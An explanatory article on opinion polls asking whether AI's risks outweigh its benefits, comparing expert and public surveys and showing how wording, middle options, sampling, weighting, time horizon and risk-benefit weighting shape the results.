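# Expert and public opinion on whether the risks of AI outweigh its benefits

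## What is being asked, and of whom

Pollsters and researchers in many countries have asked people whether artificial intelligence (AI) will do more good than harm. They have most often asked the general public, less often people who develop AI, and only occasionally soldiers, officials and legislators. The answers vary widely, partly because people disagree and partly because of how pollsters worded the question, how they recruited respondents, and what respondents took "AI" to mean.

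In the summer of 2024, 9% of AI researchers said that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). In a poll that ended on March 3, 2026, 57% of American registered voters said the same (NBC News, 2026).

These surveys put different questions to different people. The researchers could answer that risks and benefits balance. NBC's pollsters offered voters two answers, one favoring the benefits and one the risks, and recorded "a little of both" only when someone volunteered it, which 2% did. The researchers had published AI papers, worked in 92 countries and had replied to an email, while the voters were a cross-section of the American electorate. Both surveys used the word "AI", but researchers and voters may have understood it differently. Opinion may also have changed in the more than a year and a half between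 the surveys.

In 2023 the UK's Office for National Statistics asked adults in Great Britain whether AI's benefits outweighed its risks, and let them answer that the two were equal. Some 28% saw more risks, 14% saw more benefits, 43% saw an equal amount of each, and 16% did not know. O'Donovan and colleagues used some of the same questions in their survey of researchers and compared the answers. When both groups could choose a middle answer, the gap between researchers and the public was 19 percentage points, against 48 in the comparison with NBC's poll. The difference can't all be attributed to wording, because the ONS surveyed British adults in 2023 and NBC surveyed American voters in 2026. Still, the smaller figure is probably the better estimate of the gap in 2023 and 2024.

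### The net-benefit question

A net-benefit question calls for one overall verdict on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. For example, in 2024 the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, asked people to weigh up the potential benefits and risks of AI and say which outweighed the other "to society" (*Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence*). 52% said the risks outweighed the benefits, 45% said the benefits outweighed the risks, and 3% did not know or chose neither.

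A question that lists only "for" and "against" as answers, as in NBC's poll, is a forced choice. A middle option is an offered answer such as "equal" or "neither". Analysts often reduce the result to a net balance, the percentage giving the positive answer minus the percentage giving the negative one, which leaves out everyone in the middle. The net balance is −23 for NBC's poll, −7 for the Lowy Institute's Australian poll and −14 for the British one. The British result therefore looks gloomier than the Australian one by this measure, even though 52% of the Australians chose the risks and only 28% of the British did.

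Few pollsters define risk for their respondents. O'Donovan and colleagues use a broad definition from the sociologist Eugene Rosa, for whom risks are possible threats to things that people value, including health, the environment, livelihoods, markets and democratic institutions. By the same logic, a benefit is a possible gain in something people value. With definitions this wide, two respondents can give the same answer even if one is weighing a lost call-centre job against a faster diagnosis and the other is weighing human extinction against easier shopping.

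The word "outweigh" is also ambiguous. Someone who expects AI to turn out well but sees a small chance of catastrophe could say that the risks outweigh the benefits, because the possible loss is so large. The same person could say that AI will probably do more good than harm. A short poll question rarely makes clear whether the pollster wants respondents to weigh what is at stake or predict what will happen.

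People can also be both enthusiastic and worried about AI. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a survey about chatbots, 77% of respondents agreed that they felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits and 70% agreed that they felt worried about the potential risks. Since the two shares total 147%, at least 47% agreed with both statements. Researchers call people ambivalent when they rate both the risks and the benefits of AI as high. A forced choice counts an ambivalent person who leans slightly towards the risks the same as someone who sees no benefit. The UK survey avoided this by using a slider from 0 (more harms) to 100 (more benefits). The average was 56.7, slightly on the positive side, with a wide spread.

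### Samples and margins of error

A survey's population is the whole group its result should describe. For NBC, that was registered voters, which excludes unregistered adults. For O'Donovan and colleagues, it was AI researchers. Nobody keeps a list of AI researchers, so they wrote to people who had recently posted AI papers in an online repository.

Pollsters draw a probability sample at random, so that each member of the population has a known chance of being asked. An opt-in sample consists of people who volunteered, for example by signing up for an online panel. Pollsters can also draw a probability sample from a standing online panel if they recruited its members at random. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys of AI opinion, all with probability samples. One pollster dialled randomly generated telephone numbers,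 and the other four used such panels, recruited mostly by post.

Roser left out opt-in polls, citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. Opt-in samples are nonetheless the norm in research on AI attitudes. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed a database of such studies and found that only 18% used probability samples, while 43% recruited people online without trying to match the population. Informal polls, such as a show of hands at a conference or a reader poll on a website, have no designed sample.

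Even when a sample is well drawn, most of the people invited don't take part. The response rate is the share who do, and it depends on what counts as taking part. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors and report a response rate of 7.6%, which corresponds to the 7,595 who started the survey. The 4,260 whose answers they analysed are 4.3% of those invited. A low response rate biases the results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. The researchers expect some self-selection, because a survey about AI's risks is more likely to attract people who care about the subject.

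Pollsters usually correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting the responses. If people over 65 make up 20% of the population but 40% of the sample, the pollster counts each of them as half a person and everyone else as one and a third, which restores the right proportions. This works for traits the pollster can measure and compare with a census, such as age or education, but not for interest in AI, which no census records.

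The margin of error expresses how far a result may stray from the truth because the pollster asked a sample and not everybody. By convention pollsters use a 95% confidence level: if they repeated the poll 100 times, they would expect about 95 of the results to fall within the margin. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p gives a certain answer, the margin is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

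The formula gives its largest value when p is one half, so pollsters usually publish that case. For 1,000 people it is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. NBC's 57% therefore represents a range of about 54% to 60%. The Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error in election polls* explains that the margin for one answer's lead over another is roughly twice as large, because a sample with too few people on one side often has too many on the other. The risks led by 23 points in NBC's poll, well beyond that margin of about 6 points, so chance in drawing the sample cannot account for the lead.

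Doubling a sample from 1,000 to 2,000 people reduces the margin of error only from 3.1 to 2.2 points. For a group of 200 people within a sample, the margin is 6.9 points, so a poll of 1,000 adults is a poor guide to the views of smaller groups such as veterans.

Weighting also widens the margin, because it makes some people's answers count more than others'. Statisticians call the increase in variability the design effect, and the margin grows by its square root. In the example with the over-65s, the design effect is about 1.17, which raises the margin for 1,000 people from 3.1 to 3.3 points. ABC News' *Sampling Error* gives a design effect of 2.25 for American exit polls, which widens the margin by half. NBC's published margin of ±3.10 is exactly what the simple formula gives, so it doesn't account for weighting.

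This arithmetic doesn't apply to opt-in samples, because nobody knows each person's chance of being included. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from AAPOR, the American pollsters' professional association, says so explicitly. It also warns that no one can measure a poll's total error, since badly worded questions and poor interviewing add to it. Election polls give some idea of how large that error can be. Morris, in *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, compared 10,443 American election polls with the certified results and found that 23% missed by more than their theoretical margin, where one would expect 5%. Some of those misses come from wrong guesses about who will vote, a problem that polls about AI don't have. But polls on whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits also have no election result to check them against.

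### Audience and object

The audience of a survey is the people who answer, and the object is what they judge. A headline could use "military opinion on AI" for an army officer's view of AI in general, a civilian's view of autonomous weapons, or a diplomat's view of either. The officer may be thinking of a chatbot used at home, in which case we can't infer anything about weapons from the answer. The civilian's answer is about weapons, but it isn't evidence of what soldiers think. The diplomat may be giving a government's position.

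People can judge AI as a whole very differently from a particular use of it. The AI researchers who were so positive about AI overall were much less keen on its military uses. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked them how governments should change their funding of AI research, they clearly preferred healthcare and education to military AI. A favourable view of AI overall is therefore weak evidence of support for any one use of it.

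What respondents are asked to judge can also change within a single questionnaire. *Large Language Models in the UK* is about chatbots and the language models behind them, but the labels at the ends of its slider refer to "AI". The Office for National Statistics defined AI for respondents as software or machines that learn from data and do work people normally do, and gave product recommendations, facial recognition, self-driving vehicles, medical diagnostic tools and chatbots as examples. The examples included no weapons, so the British figures are best read as opinions about civilian AI.

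Each survey sets its own definition of an "AI expert", usually an author of AI papers or a speaker at AI conferences. Officials have been studied much less. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) identified only one earlier study of American policymakers, a survey of 690 local officials about the adoption of particular technologies, such as self-driving cars and autonomous surgery.

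### Military AI and degrees of human control

Military AI is any AI that armed forces use, from logistics and image analysis to weapons. An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack. Most military AI is not an autonomous weapon, so a person can welcome software that predicts when a truck needs new parts and reject a drone that selects its own human targets without contradiction.

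Governments have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons for use in international talks. The United States has its own, in a Department of Defense directive first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the American categories depend mainly on the role of the human operator, not on how sophisticated the technology is.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the target, or specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* distinguishes the two by who makes the judgement about the target. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) explains that the American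 definition of autonomous weapons includes operator-supervised ones, which a person can override but which do not wait for that person's approval. Writers often describe a human as "in the loop" when a person must approve each attack, "on the loop" when a person supervises and can intervene, and "out of the loop" when nobody does either.

A Department of Defense directive requires all these weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase does not specify when a person must decide. The directive may also change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that.

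Respondents are unlikely to have these distinctions in mind. The American definition of an autonomous weapon can include an automatic gun that shoots down incoming rockets while an operator watches, but many people would picture something else. Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at Pew, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that a notable share of Americans mentioned the films *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* when asked to describe AI's risks to society in their own words. A pollster who asks about "killer robots" and one who describes a supervised missile defence are asking about different things, even if both label the results as opinion on autonomous weapons.

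### When the polling began

Early pollsters surveyed specialists and mostly asked for predictions. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers led to headlines about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* contained complaints about the survey's framing. Pollsters began asking the public about autonomous weapons in about 2013, soon after the first American directive on them.

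Regular national polling on AI in general came later. A German project ran monthly surveys of a thousand people between 2020 and 2024, and the British government's tracker, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, started in 2021. In November 2021 Pew first asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew has repeated the question since and reports the results as one trend, but the AI that people are asked about has changed. In 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech or pictures as examples.

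## How the wording of the question changes the answer

In NBC's March 2026 poll, the share of American voters who said AI's risks outweigh its benefits was 23 percentage points larger than the share who said the opposite. In May, the polling company Verasight found American adults almost evenly divided on a similar question. The two polls differed in their wording, answer options and recruitment methods. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much some of these differences affected the results.

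### Five kinds of question

NBC News asked voters to choose one of two statements, "The benefits outweigh the risks of AI" or "The risks outweigh the benefits of AI". The pollsters rotated the order because some people favour the first answer they read or the last one they hear.

Quinnipiac University's national telephone poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also offered only two answers. In it, 34% thought AI would do more good than harm in their day-to-day lives, 55% thought it would do more harm than good, and 11% gave no opinion. That is very close to NBC's 34% to 57%, even though Quinnipiac asked people to predict AI's effect, and only on their own lives.

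Journalists sometimes change a word when they report a poll, which can change what the result means. The Washington Times (2026) reported that most voters in NBC's poll believed the "costs" of AI outweigh the benefits, but the poll had asked about risks. A cost can be certain, like a higher electricity bill, whereas a risk may never materialise. The pollster's questionnaire is therefore a safer guide to what voters meant than the news report.

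Other pollsters ask people whether they agree with a statement. For Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026), 1,000 adults rated the sentence "On balance, the benefits of AI outweigh the risks". Of these, 35% agreed, 37% disagreed and 27% chose "neither agree nor disagree". Disagreement is harder to interpret than agreement here, because someone who thinks the risks and benefits are equal could reasonably disagree. The 37% may therefore include people who don't believe the risks are greater.

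A third method is to offer two contrasting statements and ask which comes closer to the respondent's view. Research!America, a group that promotes medical research, has done this since 2020. Its first statement is that AI has "tremendous potential to bring about advancements that will improve my life", and its second is that AI "presents significant risks to my quality of life", with job loss, loss of privacy and abuse of data as examples. In Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026), 43% chose the first, 49% chose the second and about 9% were unsure. People can believe both statements, and many presumably do, so their choice doesn't quite show whether they think the risks outweigh the benefits. Only the second statement gives examples, which may also have led more people to choose it.

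Gallup, working with Bentley University, asks whether AI does more harm than good and offers a middle option. In 2026, 9% of adults chose more good than harm. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten chose more harm. The remaining adults, about half, chose the middle option or gave no answer. Gallup (2026) says attitudes have cooled after two years of improvement.

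The fifth kind of question is about feelings. In June 2026, 9% of respondents told Pew Research Center (2026) that they were "more excited than concerned" about AI in daily life, 52% were "more concerned than excited" and 37% were "equally concerned and excited". Pew rotates the order of the first two answers and always puts the third last.

People can be concerned about something and still think it worthwhile. In Quinnipiac's poll, 80% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 34% expected it to do more good than harm in their lives, so at least 14% were in both groups. Pew's 52% therefore can't be read as the share of Americans who think AI's risks outweigh its benefits.

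### Roser's comparison of five surveys

Roser compared the five American surveys, all from 2026, to see whether the overall picture depended on the question. The surveys were conducted by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Ipsos (for ABC News and The Washington Post) and the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. The pollsters weighted their results to match the adult population and published their full wording. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Annenberg asked what AI's impact on the United States would be over the next ten years, offering five answers from "very positive" to "very negative", with "equal" in the middle.

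| Survey | What people judged | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Positive | Middle | Negative | Net balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Their feelings about more AI in daily life | June 22–28 | 3,488 | 9% | 37% | 52% | −43 |
| Gallup | Whether AI does more harm or more good | May 4–11 | 3,270 | 9% | about half | nearly 40% | about −30 |
| Quinnipiac University | Good or harm in their day-to-day life | March 19–23 | 1,397 | 34% | not offered | 55% | −21 |
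| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Impact on the US over ten years | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 | 18% | 35% | 39% | −21 |
| Ipsos, for ABC News and The Washington Post | Whether AI is good or bad for society | October 9–13 | 2,545 | 2% "extremely good" | – | 17% "extremely bad" | – |

The Ipsos row gives only the two ends of the scale, so its figures aren't comparable with the others. Roser found more negative than positive answers in all five surveys, though the wording changed the size of the gap.

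The two largest leads in the table come from Pew and Gallup, which both offered a middle option, even though that should shrink the lead by drawing people from both sides. One explanation is that mildly positive people move to the middle more readily than mildly negative people do. The positive share is 25 points lower in Gallup's poll than in Quinnipiac's, which forced a choice, while the negative share is only about 16 points lower. Pew's use of the word "excited" may also have widened its lead, since someone who finds AI useful but not exciting has no obvious answer to give.

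The consistent direction appears in broad questions put to American adults in 2026, but not in every poll. Dreksler and colleagues' 2025 review found mixed evidence on whether people were more positive or negative about AI. In March 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether AI programs "like ChatGPT" were good or bad for America, and 39% gave each answer. RMG Research interviewed them online on March 9 and 10, within a week of the end of NBC's poll. Naming ChatGPT may have led people to think of a tool they use rather than AI in general.

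### Why NBC and Verasight disagree

NBC's net balance is −23, and Verasight's is −2 (35% − 37%). The most obvious difference between the two questions is that Verasight offered a middle answer, which 27% of respondents chose, and NBC didn't.

To see how much this matters, drop everyone who didn't take a side and calculate the positive share of those who remain:

positive share = positive / (positive + negative).

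This share is 34 / (34 + 57), or 37%, for NBC and 35 / (35 + 37), or 49%, for Verasight. If the middle option were the whole explanation and drew proportionally from both sides, the two shares would be about equal. They differ by 11 points before rounding, so sampling error is unlikely to be the cause.

By the same arithmetic, the middle option accounts for about 5 of the 21 points between the polls and leaves 16 unexplained. If only 72% of NBC's voters had taken a side, as in Verasight's poll, and had split in the same ratio as they actually did, about 27% would have chosen the benefits and 45% the risks, for a net balance of −18.

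This calculation assumes that the people in the middle would divide like everyone else, and NBC's data support that. Earlier in the interview, the same voters rated their feelings about AI on a scale with a neutral point, and 26% were positive, 27% neutral and 46% negative. Among those who weren't neutral, 36% were positive, almost the same share as on the forced choice.

Another possible explanation for the gap is agreement bias. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster shows them, perhaps out of politeness or to save effort. Verasight's statement favoured AI, so this would have raised the positive result. To explain the gap, about 8 of the 35 points of agreement would have to come from people who would have chosen the risks if shown both sides.

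Verasight's *March 2026 Variety Survey* (2026) had asked 3,846 members of the same panel a similar question two months earlier, without asking them to agree or disagree with a statement. They chose among four answers, from benefits "significantly" outweighing the harms to the reverse, with no middle option, and 48% chose the benefits and 52% the harms. If agreement bias had inflated the May result, the positive share in March should have been well below May's 49%, but it was only one point lower. The March survey ran from March 17 to 19, two weeks after NBC finished, so a change in opinion between March and May isn't the explanation either.

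The March question is an imperfect test of agreement bias because its introduction asked whether "the benefits outweigh the harms" without mentioning the opposite view, so people inclined to agree could still have leaned towards the benefits. But agreement bias probably explains little of the gap. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which also offered no middle option, only 41% agreed that AI was having a positive impact on society overall, even though respondents who agreed out of habit would have raised that figure.

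NBC polled registered voters and Verasight polled all adults, but this difference doesn't seem to matter much. Quinnipiac also polled all adults and found a positive share of 38%, close to NBC's. Napolitan polled registered voters and found 50%, close to Verasight's.

The results do vary with how the pollsters found people. NBC reached its voters by telephone and by text messages that led to an online survey, and Quinnipiac dialled random numbers. Napolitan's voters answered online. Verasight recruits its online panel partly through random postal addresses and random text messages and partly through "dynamic online targeting". Answering online can't be the reason by itself, since Annenberg's panel is also online and only 32% of its respondents were positive. The difference is more likely due to who joins. People who accept online invitations to take paid surveys may be more at ease with technology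 than the average American, a problem that affects opt-in samples generally.

There is some evidence for this in how many people use AI. In NBC's poll, 56% of voters had used an AI platform in the previous two or three months. In Verasight's June survey, about 69% had done so in the previous 30 days, although Verasight named eight tools, which could have helped people remember using one. In Annenberg's summer survey, about 37% of people who had used AI in the past month were positive about it, compared with 14% of those who hadn't. As a rough estimate, a 13-point increase in the share of users would raise the overall positive share by about 3 points, which is only about a quarter of the 11-point gap.

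The rest of the gap between NBC's and Verasight's results could come from other differences between the panels or from details of wording that nobody has tested separately. Finding out would require asking Verasight's panel NBC's exact question. For now, NBC's result looks like the better guide to how Americans answer a forced choice, because Quinnipiac's poll of a random telephone sample got nearly the same result in the same month.

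The NBC and Verasight results are more alike for strong opinions, which were more often negative than positive. Verasight's March respondents were almost evenly divided overall, but 24% thought the harms significantly outweighed the benefits and 10% thought the reverse. In May, 13% strongly disagreed that the benefits outweigh the risks and 8% strongly agreed. Among NBC's voters, 22% felt very negative about AI and 5% very positive. A net balance doesn't show this pattern because it counts mild and strong opinions equally.

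### Question order and context

Earlier questions in a survey can affect what respondents think about when they answer a question about AI. NBC asked voters whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits near the end of a long political interview. They had already rated AI in a list that included Donald Trump, Iran and the immigration service, and had said which party would deal with AI better. A third had answered that neither would do a good job. Quinnipiac's respondents had just said how excited and how concerned they were about AI, and those who answered "very concerned" may have felt some pressure to be consistent in their next answers.

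Judging AI alongside other technologies doesn't seem to have changed answers much in two Verasight polls. In March, respondents judged AI in a set with airplanes, cars, the internet, social media and nuclear weapons. AI might look fairly harmless next to nuclear weapons, which 77% thought did more harm than good, but worse next to airplanes, which 89% thought did more good. In May, respondents judged AI through a separate statement, and 49% were positive, compared with 48% in March. However, the wording changed as well, and the list could have had two opposite effects that cancelled out.

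The proper way to measure such effects is a survey experiment, in which pollsters show different versions of a survey to randomly chosen groups. Verasight ran one in June on a proposal to make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a publicly owned fund. Among 841 people told that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it, 64% supported it. Among 849 told only that "a Senator" had, 69% did. Chance and weighting could produce a difference of about 5 points between groups of this size, so the name may have had no effect on total support. Reversing the order of the questions for one randomly chosen group would similarly show whether NBC's earlier questions had made the voters it polled gloomier.

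### Now, in ten years or in twenty

Pollsters also ask about different periods. Some ask people to judge AI as it is today, others ask for a forecast, and NBC and Verasight did not specify a period. Someone who finds today's chatbots useful but fears future AI could honestly give opposite answers to questions about the present and the future.

Americans are slightly more positive about AI's future impact than about its impact today. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, 10% called AI's current impact on society positive, 35% called it negative and a majority called it mixed. When Annenberg's researchers asked about the next ten years, 18% expected a positive impact and 39% a negative one. Among people who answered either positive or negative, the positive share rises from 22% to 32%. But Ipsos asked about society and Annenberg about the United States, and the surveys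 used different panels, so the difference can't all be attributed to the time horizon.

In Verasight's surveys of one panel, asking about AI's past effects instead of its future effects made no visible difference. In March, 51% agreed that AI will improve their daily life, and in June, 50% agreed that AI has already made their daily life easier.

Nor does the horizon seem to matter much for jobs, on which Americans are pessimistic at any distance:

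- With no period specified, 70% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities and 7% expected an increase.
- Over the next decade, nearly eight in ten expected fewer jobs and 6% expected more, according to Semafor's account of the Gallup survey.
- Over the next 20 years, 71% of Pew Research Center's respondents expected fewer jobs and 5% expected more.

Pew offered "not sure" as an answer and 14% chose it, which could explain why its figure is lower than Gallup's.

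### "You" and "society"

People tend to be more positive about AI's effect on their own lives than about its effect on society. Half of Verasight's June respondents said AI had made their daily life easier, but only 41% thought its impact on society was positive. The same people answered both questions, so differences in sampling can't explain the 9-point gap.

Pew also found that U.S. adults are more negative about AI's effect on society than on their own lives, using questions that left more room for neutral answers. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that 16% see the effect on society as positive and 40% as negative, a net balance of −24 points. For their own lives, 23% see it as positive and 31% as negative, a net balance of −8 points.

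The contrast is larger on questions about work. In Quinnipiac's poll, 70% of respondents expected fewer job opportunities, but only 30% of those with jobs were concerned that AI might make their own obsolete. Both answers can be right, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that people underestimate their personal risk. If AI eliminated one job in twenty, there would be fewer jobs, but most workers would have been right not to worry about losing theirs.

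The gap between answers about "you" and answers about "society" doesn't appear in every survey. A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026) found that 25.5% of Americans thought AI would be very or extremely beneficial for society, and 25.3% thought so for themselves. These figures count only people who expected large benefits. The other surveys also counted mild and negative opinions, which may account for most of the gap.

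When a pollster asks simply about "AI", respondents have to decide whether to consider their own lives or society. For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the newsletter Second Raven repeated an Ipsos question and used an AI interviewer to ask people what they had been thinking about. Those who had thought of their own daily experience gave almost the opposite answers to those who had thought of society. If that holds more widely, two polls with identical wording could still disagree because something earlier in one of them made people think about their own lives.

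Respondents also have to decide which uses of AI to consider, and this can reverse the result. Among Quinnipiac's respondents, 43% expected more good than harm in health care and 45% expected more harm, but for education the figures were 27% and 64%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about 13 areas over two surveys in 2026. Only medical research had a positive net balance, at +41, and personal privacy had the lowest, at −63.

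## Risk and benefit as two separate judgements

Someone who expects AI to change very little and someone who expects both new cures and mass unemployment could each say that its risks and benefits are "about equal". Asking about risk and benefit separately distinguishes these views. It can also help show whether groups disagree about the risks, the benefits or both.

In Pew Research Center's 2025 survey *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, American adults rated AI's risks and benefits for society separately. For risks, 57% chose high or very high, 26% medium and 6% low or very low, while 11% were unsure. For benefits, 25% chose high or very high, 41% medium and 18% low or very low, while 15% were unsure. Only 15% rated both high. The other figures in the table below are calculated by subtraction, and "not high" includes medium, low and unsure.

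| | Benefits high | Benefits not high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risks high** | 15% | 42% | 57% |
| **Risks not high** | 10% | 33% | 43% |
| **Total** | 25% | 75% | 100% |

Most of the 42% who saw high risks without high benefits would presumably say that the risks outweigh the benefits, and most of the 10% with the opposite ratings would say the reverse. The ambivalent 15% could go either way, and many would probably choose a middle option if they had one. The remaining 33% gave a mixture of responses. Someone who rated both medium might answer "equal", someone who rated the benefits medium and the risks low would favour the benefits, and someone unsure about both might not answer.

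The two ratings therefore determine only about half of the answers to a forced choice. The share choosing the benefits could be anywhere from 10% to 58%, depending on how the ambivalent people and the mixed group would choose. NBC's 34% is within that range. In NBC's poll, 57% of voters said the risks outweigh the benefits, and in Pew's, 57% of respondents rated the risks high. The match is a coincidence, because about a quarter of that Pew group also rated the benefits high.

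The two ratings were almost unrelated. Among people who saw high benefits, about 60% also saw high risks, compared with 56% of everyone else. The reasons people gave suggest why. Those who rated the risks high most often mentioned the erosion of human abilities and connections (27%), followed by harm to accurate information (18%), difficulty controlling AI (17%) and its use for crime or other malicious purposes (11%). Those who rated the benefits high mostly mentioned efficiency (41%) or an expansion of human and technological abilities, such as faster medical progress (23%). Saving time at work doesn't prevent fake videos, for example, so a person can expect both high benefits and high risks.

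However, some people didn't keep the two judgements apart. About a third of those who rated the benefits low said this was because AI would erode human abilities and connections, which is a harm rather than a lack of benefits. They may have treated the question about benefits as another chance to say they disliked AI.

### Ambivalent scientists and a sceptical public

*Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) surveyed 2,352 scientists at American institutions who had published papers related to AI. The scientists rated the likelihood of five benefits, such as a stronger economy and better health, and five harms, such as lost jobs and threats to personal liberty, on a scale from 1 ("not at all likely") to 7 ("certain"). A sample of 2,700 American adults had rated the same outcomes in early 2020 for *Whose AI?*, by Bao, Krause and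 colleagues.

The scientists and the public considered the harms equally likely, with an average rating of 4.6 in both groups, but the scientists considered the benefits more likely, at 4.8 against 3.9. The widest gap was over whether AI would strengthen the American economy, which scientists rated 5.2 and the public 3.7. The surveys were two years apart and both came before ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to opinion today. But they suggest that the scientists were more optimistic because they expected more benefits, not because they were less worried.

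Bao then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. The analyst chooses the number of groups and names them. Bao, Calice and Brossard published a version of the study in 2025, and O’Donovan and colleagues report its results:

| Profile | Risks | Benefits | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | High | High | 40.9% | 21.2% |
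| Ambiguous | Medium | Medium | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | Low | High | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | High | Low | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | Low | Low | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Only the positive and sceptical profiles imply a clear answer to whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. About 30% of the scientists and 30% of the public fit one of these profiles, but most of those scientists are positive, while most of those members of the public are sceptical. The other 70% of each group rate the risks and benefits about equally, so their answer depends on how they weigh the two.

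The exact percentages deserve some caution because the boundaries between profiles clearly depend on the analyst's choices. Bao's dissertation used the same survey of scientists but classed 21% of them as sceptical and 9% as ambiguous, compared with 9.5% and 28.8% in the published study. It also classed 29% of the public as ambivalent and found no purely positive group among them. About 41% of scientists were ambivalent in both versions, well above the public's share each time.

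Ambivalent scientists expected about as much benefit as the positive ones, so many of them might also say that the benefits outweigh the risks. But they agreed less that society is prepared for AI's potential effects, averaging 2.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.6 for the positive scientists and 1.6 for the sceptics. A favourable verdict from the ambivalent group would therefore not mean that they were satisfied with how society is handling AI.

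### How people weigh risk against benefit

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) estimated how much weight people give to risk and to benefit when they reach an overall verdict on AI. Their public sample was 1,100 people from a German survey panel, chosen to resemble the population. Their 119 academic AI experts, 77 of them from Germany, came from the researchers' own contacts and from lists of recent authors and speakers.

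The researchers wrote 71 short descriptions of things AI might do or cause, such as "AI promotes innovation" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Each participant rated a random 15 of them on six-point scales with no middle answer. The ratings covered how likely the development was within ten years, how risky it was for the participant personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative it would be if it came true. The researchers called this last rating the "value". They averaged each person's ratings, converted them to a scale from −1 to +1 and fitted this equation to each group:

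value = a + b × risk + c × benefit.

The weight b is how much the value changes when the risk rating rises by one unit and the benefit rating stays the same, and c is the equivalent for benefit. The constant a is the predicted value for someone who is neutral on both.

| Group | a | b (risk) | c (benefit) | Variation in value explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (119) | −0.101 | −0.195 | 0.623 | 55% |
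| Public (1,100) | −0.036 | −0.361 | 0.703 | 82% |

Both groups gave benefit more weight than risk, the public about twice as much and the experts about three times as much. Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts discount risk more heavily than the public does. The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the study included few experts. The 95% confidence interval for the experts' weight on risk runs from −0.08 to −0.31.

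It would be easy to conclude that experts are more positive about AI because they care less about risk, but the equations don't support this. On average the experts rated risk at 0.193, benefit at 0.153 and value at −0.040. The public's averages were 0.347, −0.052 and −0.197. Putting the public's risk and benefit ratings into the experts' equation gives

−0.101 − (0.195 × 0.347) + (0.623 × −0.052) = −0.201,

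which is almost exactly the value the public actually gave. Experts who saw the same risks and benefits as the public would, by this estimate, be just as negative. Their smaller weight on risk makes little difference because they also start from a lower constant. The gap in overall value comes from how the two groups rated the risks and benefits in the first place.

On average, even the experts rated the developments' value as slightly negative, whereas O'Donovan's AI researchers were mostly favourable. The list of developments may explain much of this difference, since it included several frightening ones and a different list would have produced different averages. The public's ratings of benefit and value were also so closely related (a correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match) that many people may have treated "useful" and "positive" as nearly the same question. If so, the equation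 is partly using an opinion to predict the same opinion.

The weight people give to risks and benefits can also depend on the decision. For *What governs attitudes towards AI*, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 technology workers about six uses of AI. Perceived benefit was an important influence on attitudes towards using AI, but not towards governing it. A person who becomes convinced that AI is useful may therefore want to use it more without wanting less regulation.

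### The affect heuristic

In the German study, members of the public who gave higher risk ratings tended to give lower benefit ratings. The correlation was −0.64, on a scale where −1 means the two ratings move in exactly opposite directions and 0 means they are unrelated. Among experts, the correlation was weaker, at −0.30. Brauner and colleagues, citing a 1994 study by Alhakami and Slovic, note that psychologists had already found the same pattern for other technologies.

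The pattern is surprising because people have little reason to put up with a dangerous technology unless it is useful, so the risky technologies that survive should tend to be beneficial. The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues proposed that people often derive both judgements from affect, their general feeling about a technology, and called this shortcut the affect heuristic. Someone who likes the technology concludes that its benefits are high and its risks low, and someone who dislikes it concludes the reverse.

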